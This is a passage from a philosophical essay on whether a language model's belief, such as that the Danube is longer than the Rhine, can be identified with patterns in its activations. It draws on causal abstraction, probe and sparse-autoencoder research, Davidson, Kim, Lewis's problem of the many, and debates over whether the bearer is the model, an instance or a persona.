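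Even if the tilted probe is clearly the best choice, its value could represent either that the Danube is longer or that most texts treat it as longer. Both descriptions apply to the same number, so no choice of weights will distinguish between them.

### Causal abstraction

The test on the second activation is a small instance of a general method called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. One starts with a high-level model, which has a few variables and a rule for computing each of them from others. A map then translates states of the network into values of those variables. Finally, interventions have to agree at both levels:

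τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the high-level model, and τ translates the values in L into values in H. For a change i to the network, ω(i) is the corresponding change to H, and "Run" gives the values that result. Applying i to L, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same values as applying ω(i) to H and running that.

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of things, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The high-level model has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and an output that compares the two. In a small hand-built network with inputs of 0 or 1, two hidden units receive the first pair. One subtracts the second number from the first, the other subtracts the first from the second, and both replace negative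 results with zero. The pair 1, 1 gives activations of 0 and 0, while 1, 0 gives 1 and 0. The map therefore classifies a pair as matching if its two units have equal activations.

Suppose the first pair is 1, 1 and the second is 1, 0, so the network answers "no". A researcher replaces the activations of the second pair's units with those from a run in which that pair was 1, 1. The network should now answer "yes", because the high-level model answers "yes" when we set "the second pair matches" to true. If the network and the high-level model give the same answer after every such swap, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network.

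*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter notion, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each high-level variable its own block of low-level ones, as the hand-built network does with its pairs of units. Trained networks rarely divide so neatly into blocks of units. In one that had learned the matching task, researchers found suitable blocks only after rotating the activations, which Geiger and colleagues regard as a modest translation. In the toy network, replacing h₁ and h₂ with 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ and −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is a rotation of this kind.

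For belief, the high-level model might contain the variable "takes the Danube to be longer", with rules that lead from it to answers and cruise plans. If a map between this model and the network made every intervention have matching effects in both, we would have a good case for matching the corresponding part of the network to "believes", but only if few other high-level models would pass the same test.

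### The non-linear representation dilemma

It turns out that a great many would pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, given some fairly mild assumptions. (The swaps in question use only values that some input could produce, as in the matching example.)

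The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input;
- at every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with a unit to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right output for every input.

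The proof builds the map one layer at a time. No layer loses information, so each layer's activations determine everything the algorithm would have computed by that point, and the map can encode these results much as a lookup table could. Every layer can still lead to any output, so the map can also translate an altered result back into activations that produce the corresponding output. The network itself need not have computed any of the algorithm's intermediate results.

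Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on real networks. For the matching task, they compared several algorithms that reach the same answers in different ways. One compares both pairs separately, and another compares only the left pair before working out the rest in a single step. With linear maps, both algorithms fit much worse in the network's third layer, which seems to show where the network carries out each step, but the drop disappeared with non-linear maps. With the most complex maps, over 80 per cent of swaps came out right even in untrained networks with random weights. A third algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, stayed near 50 per cent with every map they tried, so a map that exists in theory can still be hard to learn.

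Another experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The high-level model had one variable, for the order in which the names occur. Among the language models tested, only those with 160 million weights or more learned the task. Yet non-linear maps fitted the high-level model perfectly to untrained language models of every size. The last assumption of the theorem fails here because an untrained model can't do the task, so the ability must have come from the map.

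Some information in networks seems to have a non-linear form (one study found the days of the week arranged in a circle), so a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss it. But if she allows any map, she learns almost nothing when a description passes the test. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set a limit between these two extremes.

One reply is that a good map should work on cases it wasn't fitted to. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about explanation. They accept that the network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm the theorem covers, because each map lets someone control the network. But we usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs. A child who solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should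 also be able to solve it with arrows, and a map that doesn't reflect how the system works gives us no reason to expect that kind of generalization.

The reply is convincing, but it makes the claim "This network computes whether the pairs match" depend on which new inputs we care about, as well as on the activations and one successful map. Geiger and colleagues accept that tasks often have vague boundaries. For the river model, we would have to decide whether a map for "takes the Danube to be longer" should still work when someone asks in Hungarian or describes the rivers without naming them.

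### Putnam's argument about programs

The philosopher Hilary Putnam reached a similar conclusion about physical systems in 1988. As *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) summarises it, he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite state automaton, a simple kind of program that moves from one state to another by fixed rules. The argument depends on labelling the system's states after they have occurred. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, and a wall passes through three different arrangements of molecules in the same time. If we label the first and third arrangements "A" and the second "B", the wall counts as having run the program.

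Most philosophers concluded that a system runs a program only if it would also do the right things under different conditions and its parts correspond to parts of the program. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* adds that relabeling a system's states doesn't create outputs that vary independently with distinct inputs. A wall, for example, doesn't give one result for 27 + 64 and another for 18 + 11, however we label its molecules.

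Geiger and colleagues regard the 2025 theorem as a stronger argument of the same type, because it holds even when interventions are required to agree. The objection about inputs also fails against it, since a language model does respond differently to different inputs. But the theorem claims less than Putnam did. It applies only to networks that already give the right answers, which excludes walls, and it leaves open only how the network reaches them. That is still a serious gap for anyone who wants to read beliefs off activations, because if two systems of belief would lead to the same answers, an unrestricted map can be used to match either one to the network's activations.

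### Linear maps can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that the obvious restriction, allowing only simple maps such as rotations and other linear ones, isn't enough.

In one thought experiment, a network has an activation that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no effect on anything. A second activation controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The network's grammar is normal, so it writes "The man is" and "The woman is". The first activation could be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the verb could be plural when the second activation is above 0. "The man" might then give (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" (1, −0.5).

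A researcher looks for a feature along the diagonal, halfway between the two axes. She takes the state for "the man" and replaces its component along the diagonal with the one from "the woman". This adds 1 to both activations, giving (0, 0.5), and the network writes "The man are". Her intervention carried information from an idle activation into one that affects the output, along a route that the network never uses by itself. The result therefore wrongly suggests that the network makes verbs plural for women. Sutter and colleagues call this kind of feature a parasite feature. They prove that a linear map can find one whenever a direction that separates the inputs and a direction that steers the output are clean enough, and that a rotation can also find one under stricter conditions.

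They found such a feature for this nonsensical rule in a real model, Pythia, but nobody would have believed in it anyway. Their example from arithmetic is more worrying. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that models represent this with a variable. The researchers found something that behaved like this variable in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, using a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. Copying its "nothing to carry" value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81. But when they deleted those two dimensions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. It could hardly have been relying on them, although models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

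Saying that the model uses a candidate therefore has to mean both that changing the candidate changes the output and that removing it damages the ability in ordinary runs. When Steele and colleagues located the router for a character's beliefs, they kept their map linear and tested removal as well as copying because of the 2025 theorem.

Passing these checks doesn't guarantee a unique description. Steele and colleagues fitted one eight-dimensional value slot to beliefs that the text states and another to beliefs that the model has to infer. The two slots have only about three dimensions roughly in common. Yet in the models without instruction training, each slot controlled the other kind of belief 74 to 97 per cent as strongly as it controlled its own. This suggests that the shared dimensions account for most of this control, but a researcher who had fitted only one slot could not have told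 which five dimensions were surplus.

### How much probes and features vary

The toy probes disagree because both fit the labelled examples. Researchers have measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs with real probes, which vary with the layer, the sentences used to fit them and even the instructions in the prompt.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a separate probe at every layer of four models. In a Llama with 32 layers, probes fitted to sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. The early probes had probably detected whether the city and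 the country belong together, which matches the truth of the sentence only if there is no "not".

Requiring a description to apply uniformly across subjects and sentence types can eliminate real rivals. Comparing layers also helps to explain why Bürger and colleagues needed more than one dimension for truth. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, which Bürger's group had analysed, a general truth direction and one that reverses with negation accounted for about equal shares of the truth-related variation. The reversing direction dominated in earlier layers and faded in later ones, so the one-dimensional and two-dimensional accounts of truth partly described different stages of the same computation.

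This uniformity is limited, since truth became readable much later for arithmetic than for simple facts, and probes often failed when a claim required counting or several steps of calculation. Asking the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the probe's direction. More capable models may leave less room for choice, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for affirmative sentences and the general direction become more consistent as models improve.

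Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model and data also find different features if their training starts from different random numbers, which are set by a "seed". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a Llama model and found that only 30 per cent of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a list of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be taken for a complete inventory of what the model uses.

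Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on an older model, GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 30 per cent, because the models, the number of features and the matching methods differed. The average combines many features that reappeared in nearly every run with a smaller group that almost never did. The unstable features mattered much less to the model's predictions and more often responded to superficial things such as fragments of words.

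Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as the same if their cosine was at least 0.7. The straight and tilted probes have a cosine of 0.8, so they would count as one feature, even though they classify (0.5, −1) differently. If states were spread evenly in all directions, the two probes would classify about a fifth of them differently.

The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space of activations. Each run described that region with different axes. In the toy network, the point (3, 2) has coordinates (3.6, −0.2) on the rotated axes. Both pairs are equally accurate, just as a town can have different coordinates on two maps. If the later layers use the whole region and don't depend on any particular axis, there is no fact about which features are the real ones, and more training runs won't reveal one. If the layers do depend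 on a particular axis, there is such a fact, and interventions can find it.

### Whether a log of attitudes has a unique content

Even if researchers overcame all these difficulties and knew exactly which states a network uses, they might still not know which beliefs and desires to write in Chalmers's thought log. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a talk for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, raises this problem by drawing on the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson.

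Interpretivism is the view that a system's attitudes are whichever ones the best interpretation attributes to it, where the best interpretation is the one that makes most sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. The talk's abstract argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may meet this standard equally well, even if we require the system to be ideally rational. There may then be no unique sequence of beliefs and intentions to recover, and a log's contents would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or find and justify stricter constraints.

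A small calculation shows why rationality alone isn't strict enough. A customer wants a cruise on the longer of the two rivers, and the model recommends the Danube. Here are two interpretations:

| | Ordinary interpretation | Odd interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the Danube is longer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of recommending the Danube if it is longer | 10 | 40 |
| Value of recommending the Rhine if it is longer | 10 | 2.5 |
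| Expected value of recommending the Danube | 8 | 8 |
| Expected value of recommending the Rhine | 2 | 2 |

A wrong recommendation is worth 0 on both interpretations. Each describes a coherent agent that chooses the better option. Expected value multiplies credence by value, so we can always lower one and raise the other to get the same choices. Bets don't help us decide between the interpretations, because the model's answers also depend on how much it values the payments. If they are worth 16 times as much to it when the Danube is longer, as on the odd interpretation, the rule based on the Brier score will lead it to announce 0.8, although its credence is 0.2.

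Most people would reject the odd interpretation because there is no reason for the model to care so much more about being right in one case. That judgement about which desires are plausible is not part of ideal rationality, but evidence from inside the network could support it. For example, one number might rise when the model reads that the Danube is long, and the same number might feed into quiz answers, maps and cruise plans. The odd interpretation would then have to adjust the model's values in all of these tasks by the same strange factors. Nothing would refute it, but like the lookup-table maps, it would fit only because of the adjustments.

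How much this matters for the log depends on whether evidence that fits several interpretations shows that there is no unique sequence of attitudes. An interpretivist can say that it does, because she thinks that having an attitude consists in the best interpretation attributing it. Someone who thinks that a state's content depends on what it carries information about, or on the system's history, can reply that one log is correct even if we can't identify it. Chalmers relies mostly on theories of the second kind, so the argument is less of a problem for his project than it would be for Davidson's version of it.

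An interpretivist could also keep a shorter log that records only what all the best interpretations share, as a supervaluationist might suggest. If the odd interpretation were among the best, the log would record that the model prefers to recommend the Danube but omit its credence about which river is longer. The customer would want to know that credence, because on the odd interpretation the model is recommending a river it thinks is probably the shorter one.

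## What it would take for one belief to be one event in a network

The customer might settle for less than a full log. She asked one question and got one recommendation, so she may only want to know whether, as token identity implies, an event in the network on that occasion was the model's believing that the Danube is longer.

### Why token identity looks easier

Token identity seems to avoid most of the problems with type identity, because it doesn't require a shared neural property. As Edward explains in *Defining Mind-Brain Token Identity*, it even allows pain to be one type of brain event in a person today and another type in the same person later. The river model's belief could likewise be a pattern in layer 20 this week and, after further training, a pattern in layer 31. So if Ramsey and colleagues were right about the networks that store "dogs have fur", that would not be an objection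 to token identity.

Edward also noticed that philosophers define token identity in two ways. Some require each mental event to be a brain event, others only a physical event. Oddly, under the wider definition, someone who thinks that a pain is the wince itself, and not anything inside that causes it, would count as holding that the mind is the brain. The same problem arises for the river model, since the appearance of "Yes" on the user's screen is a physical event too. If the belief were that event, token identity in the wide sense would be true and the activations would have nothing to do with it. We want to know whether the belief is an event that someone could pick out by its activations.

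### Davidson's argument

Before Donald Davidson, most philosophers assumed that we could identify particular mental events with physical ones only after finding laws that connect the two kinds. In "Mental Events" (1970) he argued that particular mental events must be physical because there are no such laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, named after his position, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

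1. Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them. Rain causes someone to believe that it is raining, and a decision to scratch her head causes her arm to rise.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. No strict law describes events in mental terms.
4. So the law that covers a mental event and its physical effect must describe the mental event in other terms. Only the physical sciences have any prospect of a closed system of strict laws, so these terms are physical.
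5. An event with a physical description is a physical event. Every mental event that causes or results from a physical one is therefore a physical event.

Davidson defended the third step by arguing that we attribute beliefs partly by asking what it would be rational for someone to believe, a standard he thought had no counterpart in physics. He restricted the argument to propositional attitudes, so it is more relevant to a language model than theories built around pain.

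The argument also relies on a difference between causing and explaining. Whether one event causes another doesn't depend on how we describe them, but an explanation does. If a bomb destroys a bridge and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the bridge to collapse, but someone who heard only that description would not understand why. Similarly, "the model's believing that the Danube is longer" could refer to the cause of the answer "Yes" even if no law contains the word "believing".

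If we grant that the river model believes anything, and that its belief caused the answer, the argument applies to it. But the strict laws, if there are any, describe the physics of the chips. The rules by which one layer computes the next aren't strict, because a power cut or a faulty memory cell can stop them from holding. Davidson said much the same about psychology, where an injury can always intervene between a state of mind and its usual result. So the argument shows at most that the belief is some physical event in a data centre, without identifying the event or showing that anyone could pick it out by its activations.

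Many critics also object to Davidson that if strict physical laws cover every effect of the belief, then being a belief seems to make no difference to what the event causes. Davidson could answer that he already assumes, in his first premise, that mental events have effects. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not answer every version of the objection, because the critics are asking which of the event's properties make a difference to its effects.

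### Same causes and effects, or same property

To identify a belief with an event in the network, we need to know when two descriptions pick out the same event. In 1969 Davidson proposed that events are the same if they have all the same causes and all the same effects. On this view, flipping the light switch, illuminating the room and alerting the burglar are one event under three descriptions. This criterion suits an engineer, because she can learn about causes and effects by intervening on the network. If the question caused a pattern of activations, and that pattern led to "Yes" and to the Danube cruise, she has some evidence that the pattern is the belief.

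W. V. O. Quine objected that the criterion is circular, because causes and effects are events, and we can't count them until we know which of them are identical. In 1985 Davidson switched to Quine's criterion, by which events are identical if they occupy the same region of space and time. This causes trouble in a network because a single activation vector may record both that the Danube is longer and that the user is writing in English. If the two beliefs occupy the same chips for the same microseconds, they are one event by this criterion, even though only one of them is relevant to the cruise.

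Jaegwon Kim distinguished events much more finely. In his view, an event is an object's having a property at a time, and events are identical only if they involve the same object, property and time. Flipping the switch and alerting the burglar are then two events because they involve different properties.

By Kim's criterion, token identity requires type identity. Suppose the model's believing that the Danube is longer is the same event as its having activation vector h. Then the two events involve the same property, so believing that the Danube is longer is the property of having h. That is a type identity, and every objection to type identities applies to it, including the argument from vagueness. Someone who wants to accept token identity without type identity has to reject Kim's account of events or show that it allows this.

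### Schneider's argument

Schneider (2011), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism Cannot Appeal to Token Identity*, argues that non-reductive physicalists cannot appeal to token identity. They hold that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them, and they often use token identity to explain the dependence. She treats an event much as Kim does, and then asks what a property is.

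Properties may be universals, so that the redness of one tomato is the same thing as the redness of the next. An instance of a universal then has the nature of that universal. Some philosophers think this nature is something inner, independent of what the property does. If believing and having h are two properties, their inner natures differ. Each instance has only the nature of its own property, so nothing can be an instance of both. Other philosophers think a property's nature consists in its causal powers. Two properties must then differ in at least one power, which the instances of one have and the instances of the other lack, so again nothing can be an instance of both.

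Schneider discusses one way out, which she credits to Michael Huemer: only some of a property's powers may be essential to it. One event could then have the power essential to believing, such as leading to the answer "Yes", and also a power essential to having h, such as raising the probability of "Yes" to exactly 0.97. She finds this bizarre, because the power to produce exactly 0.97 would be both essential and inessential to the same instance.

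That doesn't seem to follow. Being a doctor requires a medical degree and being a mother doesn't, yet the same woman can be both, because these are only requirements for belonging to each type. Schneider could reply that a woman, unlike an instance of a property, doesn't get her whole nature from a type. But an opponent of Schneider's can deny that an instance of a property gets its whole nature from one type.

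The other possibility is that properties are tropes. A trope is a particular case of a property, such as the redness of this tomato, which exists nowhere else. "Redness" then stands for a set of tropes that resemble one another. Schneider accepts that token identity is coherent on this view, but argues that it is no longer non-reductive. If every case of believing is a physical trope, treating belief as a separate type is only another way of sorting the same physical items.

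This is a problem for Schneider's opponents, but hardly for someone who hopes to match beliefs to activations and would welcome a reduction. He still has to decide which tropes belong in the set for "believes that the Danube is longer", and that set has borderline members. He could also return to Davidson's events, which are not instances of properties. Schneider sets these events aside because she considers the criticisms of them decisive, so her own argument doesn't independently refute them.

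### Where the event begins and ends

Suppose, then, that one event can be both a belief and a pattern of activations. We still have to say which pattern. Let the network have forty layers, and let the question take up ten positions, including the markers around the user's turn. There are then 400 activation vectors. An event in this grid needs a first and a last layer and a first and a last position. There are 40 × 41 / 2 = 820 unbroken runs of layers and 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 unbroken runs of positions, which makes 820 × 55 = 45,100 unbroken blocks. (If the event may have gaps, there are more than 10¹²⁰ possible collections of vectors.)

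Most of these blocks can be ruled out. One that ends before "Rhine", for instance, contains nothing about the second river. Interventions like those used in causal abstraction would exclude many more. Suppose they show that the belief certainly includes layers 18 to 22 at positions 9 and 10, that it may start as low as layer 14 and end as high as layer 26, and that it may or may not include position 8, the position of "Rhine". That leaves five choices for the first layer, five for the last and two for the first position, which makes fifty possible blocks. The smallest contains 10 vectors and the largest 39. No measurement gives a reason to choose a block that ends at layer 24 over one that ends at layer 25.

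In 1980 the philosopher Peter Unger pointed out that ordinary objects have this problem too. Lewis (1999), in *Many, but almost one*, illustrates it with a cloud, a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually towards the edge. Many collections of droplets have an equal claim to be the cloud. If they all count, there are many clouds, and if none does, there is no cloud, but we can see that there is one. He also uses Peter Geach's example of Tibbles, a cat on a mat who is shedding. 1,000 of her hairs are so loose that it is unclear whether they are still parts of her. Tibbles with all these hairs, Tibbles without the first, Tibbles without the second and so on make at least 1,001 things on the mat with an equal claim to be a cat.

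One might answer that the 1,001 are only parcels of matter that constitute a cat, and that none of them is itself a cat. Lewis objects that these parcels are the size and shape of a cat, move like a cat and purr. If they are cats, adding Tibbles brings the total to 1,002. Similarly, if the belief is distinct from all fifty blocks, each block still leads to "Yes", so one answer now has fifty-one causes.

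Lewis gives two answers of his own. The first is that exactly one candidate is a cat, but we have never decided which. This is supervaluationism again, since it is true that there is one cat on the mat, although no particular candidate is definitely the cat. The second is that all the candidates are cats, but they overlap so much that they are almost identical, and for everyday purposes we count them as one. Lewis thought the answers support each other. *Lewis vs Lewis on the problem of the many* (2014) rejects the first and defends the second by itself.

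For a belief in a network, the first answer works better. Any two of Geach's cats differ by at most two hairs, but the smallest of the fifty blocks contains only 10 of the 39 vectors in the largest, so it would be a stretch to call those two blocks almost identical. We might still count them as one because they do the same job, but Lewis's reason for counting the cats as one was their overlap.

On the first answer, it is true that the belief is one of the fifty blocks, but only if every admissible candidate is a block of activations. If ordinary usage also allows us to say that the belief lasts until the word appears on the screen, it isn't true that the belief is an event in the network.

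### Evans's argument about vague identity

Someone might prefer to say that the belief itself has blurred edges, like a fog bank, and that it is therefore vague whether it is the same event as a given block. In 1978 Gareth Evans published a very short argument against this sort of claim. Let a be the belief and b the block:

- Suppose it is vague whether a is b.
- Then b has the property of being something of which it is vague whether it is a.
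- But a lacks this property, because a is definitely a.
- So a and b differ in a property, and by Leibniz's law a is not b.

If the event itself is vague, the argument works, and the belief is definitely not that block. By the same reasoning, it is not any of the other forty-nine.

If the vagueness is only in our words, the second line of Evans's argument fails. "The belief" picks out different blocks depending on how we make the phrase precise, so we can't move from "it is vague whether the belief is this block" to a claim about the block itself. Lewis reads Evans as rejecting vagueness in things but accepting that identity *sentences* can be vague. Lewis also grants that a theory of vague objects can be consistent. Two such objects might share some of their precise versions and still be definitely distinct.

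A defender of blurred events can still accept a form of token identity by saying that the belief is a blurred physical event, such as the activity around the middle layers shortly after "Rhine". On this view, the event has no exact list of vectors, though an engineer would normally want one.

### Whose belief it is

Kim's criterion also requires an object, and on any view a belief must belong to someone or something. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare candidates for what would have the beliefs in the case of a language model.

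One candidate for what holds the belief is the model itself, meaning an architecture with a particular set of weights. Chalmers objects that the model is abstract and doesn't change during a conversation. Nothing happens to it when a customer asks a question, just as nothing happens to the novel *Middlemarch* when someone opens a copy. The model also behaves so differently across conversations that no coherent set of beliefs fits all its behavior.

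Hardware exists at a place and time, but it doesn't correspond one-to-one with conversations. A company may process one turn of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip can work on many conversations at once. Chalmers and others have therefore turned to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with an online shopping cart, which is one real cart that we can add things to, even though many machines around the world implement it.

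In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation, and he credits them with "quasi-beliefs". If a company switches to another model halfway through a conversation, the thread continues, but the virtual instance of the old model ends.

Beckmann and Butlin think switching models partway through a text brings in a new mind. A model's attention heads store lists of numbers for each token, and later positions draw on them. At the 101st token, a Llama model with 70 billion weights draws on 64,000 such connections (8 heads in each of 80 layers, for 100 earlier positions). Another model can't use these numbers, so it reads the transcript from the beginning and computes its own. If the switch came after "His hunger" in the carrot poem, the plan to end on "rabbit" would disappear with the stored numbers,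 and the new model might end the line with "habit".

Beckmann and Butlin also propose that a mind might be a persona, a stable character with fairly coherent beliefs and values, such as the helpful assistant. In long conversations, some models drift from the assistant towards a character who claims to be conscious. On what they call the instance-persona view, one mind has then replaced another. On the model-persona view, all the conversations in which a model adopts a certain character belong to a single mind. That mind could believe something in one conversation and its opposite in another at the same time, if two users had told it different things. Beckmann and Butlin find this strange but do not think it refutes the view.

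In a small experiment that bears on the river question, they measured activations in the model Qwen 3 along a direction that separates the assistant from other characters, during a conversation that made the model drift. When they held the activations near the assistant's end while the model wrote its replies, the values on the user's words hardly changed. The network seems to use the direction to represent the user during the user's turn. "Rhine" is one of the user's words, so if a persona is active only while the model writes, an event at "Rhine" is not an event in the persona's mind, and the belief would have to start later.

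Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that the persona remains active throughout because the network is ready to return to it. In a second experiment, they changed the stored numbers for the model's own earlier replies by about 15 per cent along the same direction. They then asked each version ten times who it was. Every answer from the unedited model included the self-description "ghost in the machine", and every answer from the edited one included "language model". The character in the next reply therefore depends partly on the stored numbers for earlier replies. These results are preliminary and come from one model.

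The customer doesn't need this debate settled. Her exchange is short and the model and character don't change, so the virtual instance, the thread and the instance-persona all involve nearly the same stretch of processing. They would involve different stretches if she returned to the conversation after an upgrade and asked whether the model still believed what it had told her.

### Computation or hardware

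An activation is a number, and a computer can store the same number in different ways. So calling a belief a pattern of activations could mean that it is a step in a computation or that it is the electrical charges that carry out that step. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two versions of functionalism that differ in a similar way. Putnam identified mental states with states of the abstract machine that describes a creature's thinking. Lewis identified them with whatever states play the roles that everyday psychology assigns to belief and desire. Lewis's version allows the belief to be an event in the chips, and Davidson's argument also places it there.

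The choice affects how many events there are. Suppose the company runs the customer's question on two servers at once, as a precaution, and shows her only the output of one:

| When events are identical | Events in the two runs |
|---|---|
| Same causes and effects | two, because only one run led to the answer on her screen |
| Same place and time | two |
| Same object, property and time, if the object is a server | two |
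| Same object, property and time, if the object is one virtual instance | one |

The last row assumes that both runs belong to the same virtual instance. It also assumes that believing is a property of the computation, since the two machines might hold the numbers in different physical forms.

More commonly, a conversation moves to a second server between turns. Companies usually don't copy the stored numbers, because that is expensive. Instead, the second server runs the same model over the transcript again and produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Beckmann and Butlin think this could be described either as a new virtual instance that begins by repeating its predecessor's history, or as one virtual instance that continues and has its internal states rebuilt.

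On both descriptions, the event at "Rhine" happens twice, at different times, although the customer asked only once. If that event was the model's belief, there were two belief events. This isn't absurd, since a person can have the same thought twice, but it means we can't assume that each answer in the transcript corresponds to exactly one belief event in the data centre.

Identifying the event with what happens in the hardware brings back the problem of the many at a smaller scale. A layer's computation may extend over several chips, whose charges leak and whose wires warm up. It is unclear whether the event includes the last few electrons in a memory cell, just as it is unclear whether Tibbles the cat includes her loosest hair. An engineer can match each activation to a set of memory cells, but she can't draw an exact physical boundary around the event.

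### Stored beliefs

If Chalmers is right, the idle river model's belief about the Danube lies in its weights. The weights don't change while the model is idle, so the belief would not be an event.

We could speak of particular states instead. Buchanan and Grzankowski, in *The Essence of the Mental*, adopt a view like Kim's and treat a state as an event that lasts. The weights' having certain values from March to October would then be one long event. But the same weights store both the model's belief about the Danube and its belief that Paris is the capital of France. The two beliefs are therefore one state by the criterion of place and time, and also by the criterion of causes and effects if the weights act only as a whole. Kim's criterion can separate them, because being disposed to answer correctly about the Danube is a different property from being disposed to answer correctly about Paris.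 But identifying a belief with a state of the weights then requires an identity between properties.

Token identity therefore loses most of its advantage for stored beliefs, unless researchers can find a separate part of the weights for each belief. Network A had no such parts, and the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

### Horgan and Tye's objection

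Even an occurrent belief could be matched to any of fifty blocks, and each block might be taken as a computation or as an event in the chips. In *Against the Token Identity Theory*, Horgan and Tye (1985) use this kind of abundance to object to identifying mental events with neural events. If many neural events have an equal claim to be a certain mental event, identifying it with any one of them would be arbitrary. It can't be identical to all of them, because they differ from one another, so it is identical to none.

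A supervaluationist can accept that every particular choice is arbitrary and still deny the conclusion. For the same reason, Tibbles the cat is still a physical thing even though we haven't decided whether her loose hairs are part of her.

Buchanan and Grzankowski offer further candidates, though in answer to a different objection, inspired by Saul Kripke and Tyler Burge. According to that objection, it seems that a belief about Oscar could not have been the same belief without being about Oscar, but any particular brain event could have occurred in someone whose surroundings gave it a different content or none. The belief and the brain event therefore differ in what is possible for them, so they can't be identical. The same argument applies to the river model. If its training texts had used "Danube" for some other river, the same activations might have had nothing to do with the Danube.

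Fred Feldman answered the argument about pain by denying that any particular pain had to hurt. One could similarly deny that any particular belief had to be a belief. Davidson's later comparison with sunburn supports this reply. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but it is still a condition of the skin, and a lamp could have caused the same condition in the same skin. Richard Boyd answered that brain events constitute mental events without being identical to them, as clay constitutes a statue. Buchanan and Grzankowski find this incomplete because, if the statue is physical, we can still ask which physical thing it is.

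They reply that many physical things occupy the same place but differ in what is essential to them. On their view, a brain event that merely happens to be about Oscar coincides with another that couldn't have been about anything else, and the second event is the belief. This would answer the objection from Kripke and Burge, but it requires accepting a great many coinciding things. It does little to answer Horgan and Tye. If the block from layer 15 to layer 25 has a coinciding event that is essentially about the Danube, so do the other forty-nine blocks, and we must still choose which of the fifty events is the belief.

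Lewis's alternative was that what is possible for a thing depends partly on how we refer to it, so the same object can have one set of possibilities as a cat and another as cat-matter. "The belief could not have been about another river" and "the block could have been" might then both be true of one event. *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism* uses Lewis's theory to defend a view on which mental properties are not physical ones. Anyone who accepts Lewis's theory can still hold that the belief and the block are the same event, without adding anything to the fifty blocks.

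### The conditions, applied to the river model

For the model's belief that the Danube is longer to be one particular event in its network, all of the following must hold:

1. **Something happens that could be the belief.** While the model answers, it has activations, so this condition holds if we grant that it believes anything. It fails for the stored belief of an idle model.
2. **One event can be both a belief and a pattern of activations, even if the two properties differ.** Davidson's events and tropes allow this, and Kim's events don't. No experiment on the river model will decide between them.
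3. **The belief has a bearer.** For one short exchange with one model, the virtual instance will do, with some doubt about whether a persona is present during the user's turn.
4. **The level is fixed.** The engineer can choose the computation or the chips. She has to keep to her choice when she counts events, and nothing in the word "believes" makes it for her.
5. **Some pattern has the causes and effects of the belief.** Asking about the rivers must bring it about, changing it must change both the answer and the choice of cruise, and removing it must damage the model's ability to get them right. A high probability of "Yes" shows none of this, so the condition is not yet met. The nearest result from real models is the slot that Steele and colleagues found, which controls what a model answers about the colour of a cup in a story.
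6. **Every pattern with an equal claim lies in the network.** The fifty blocks would meet this condition, but they were only supposed. Until someone has done the experiments that the fifth condition requires, nobody knows which patterns have an equal claim.

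## Attributing beliefs without matching them to activations

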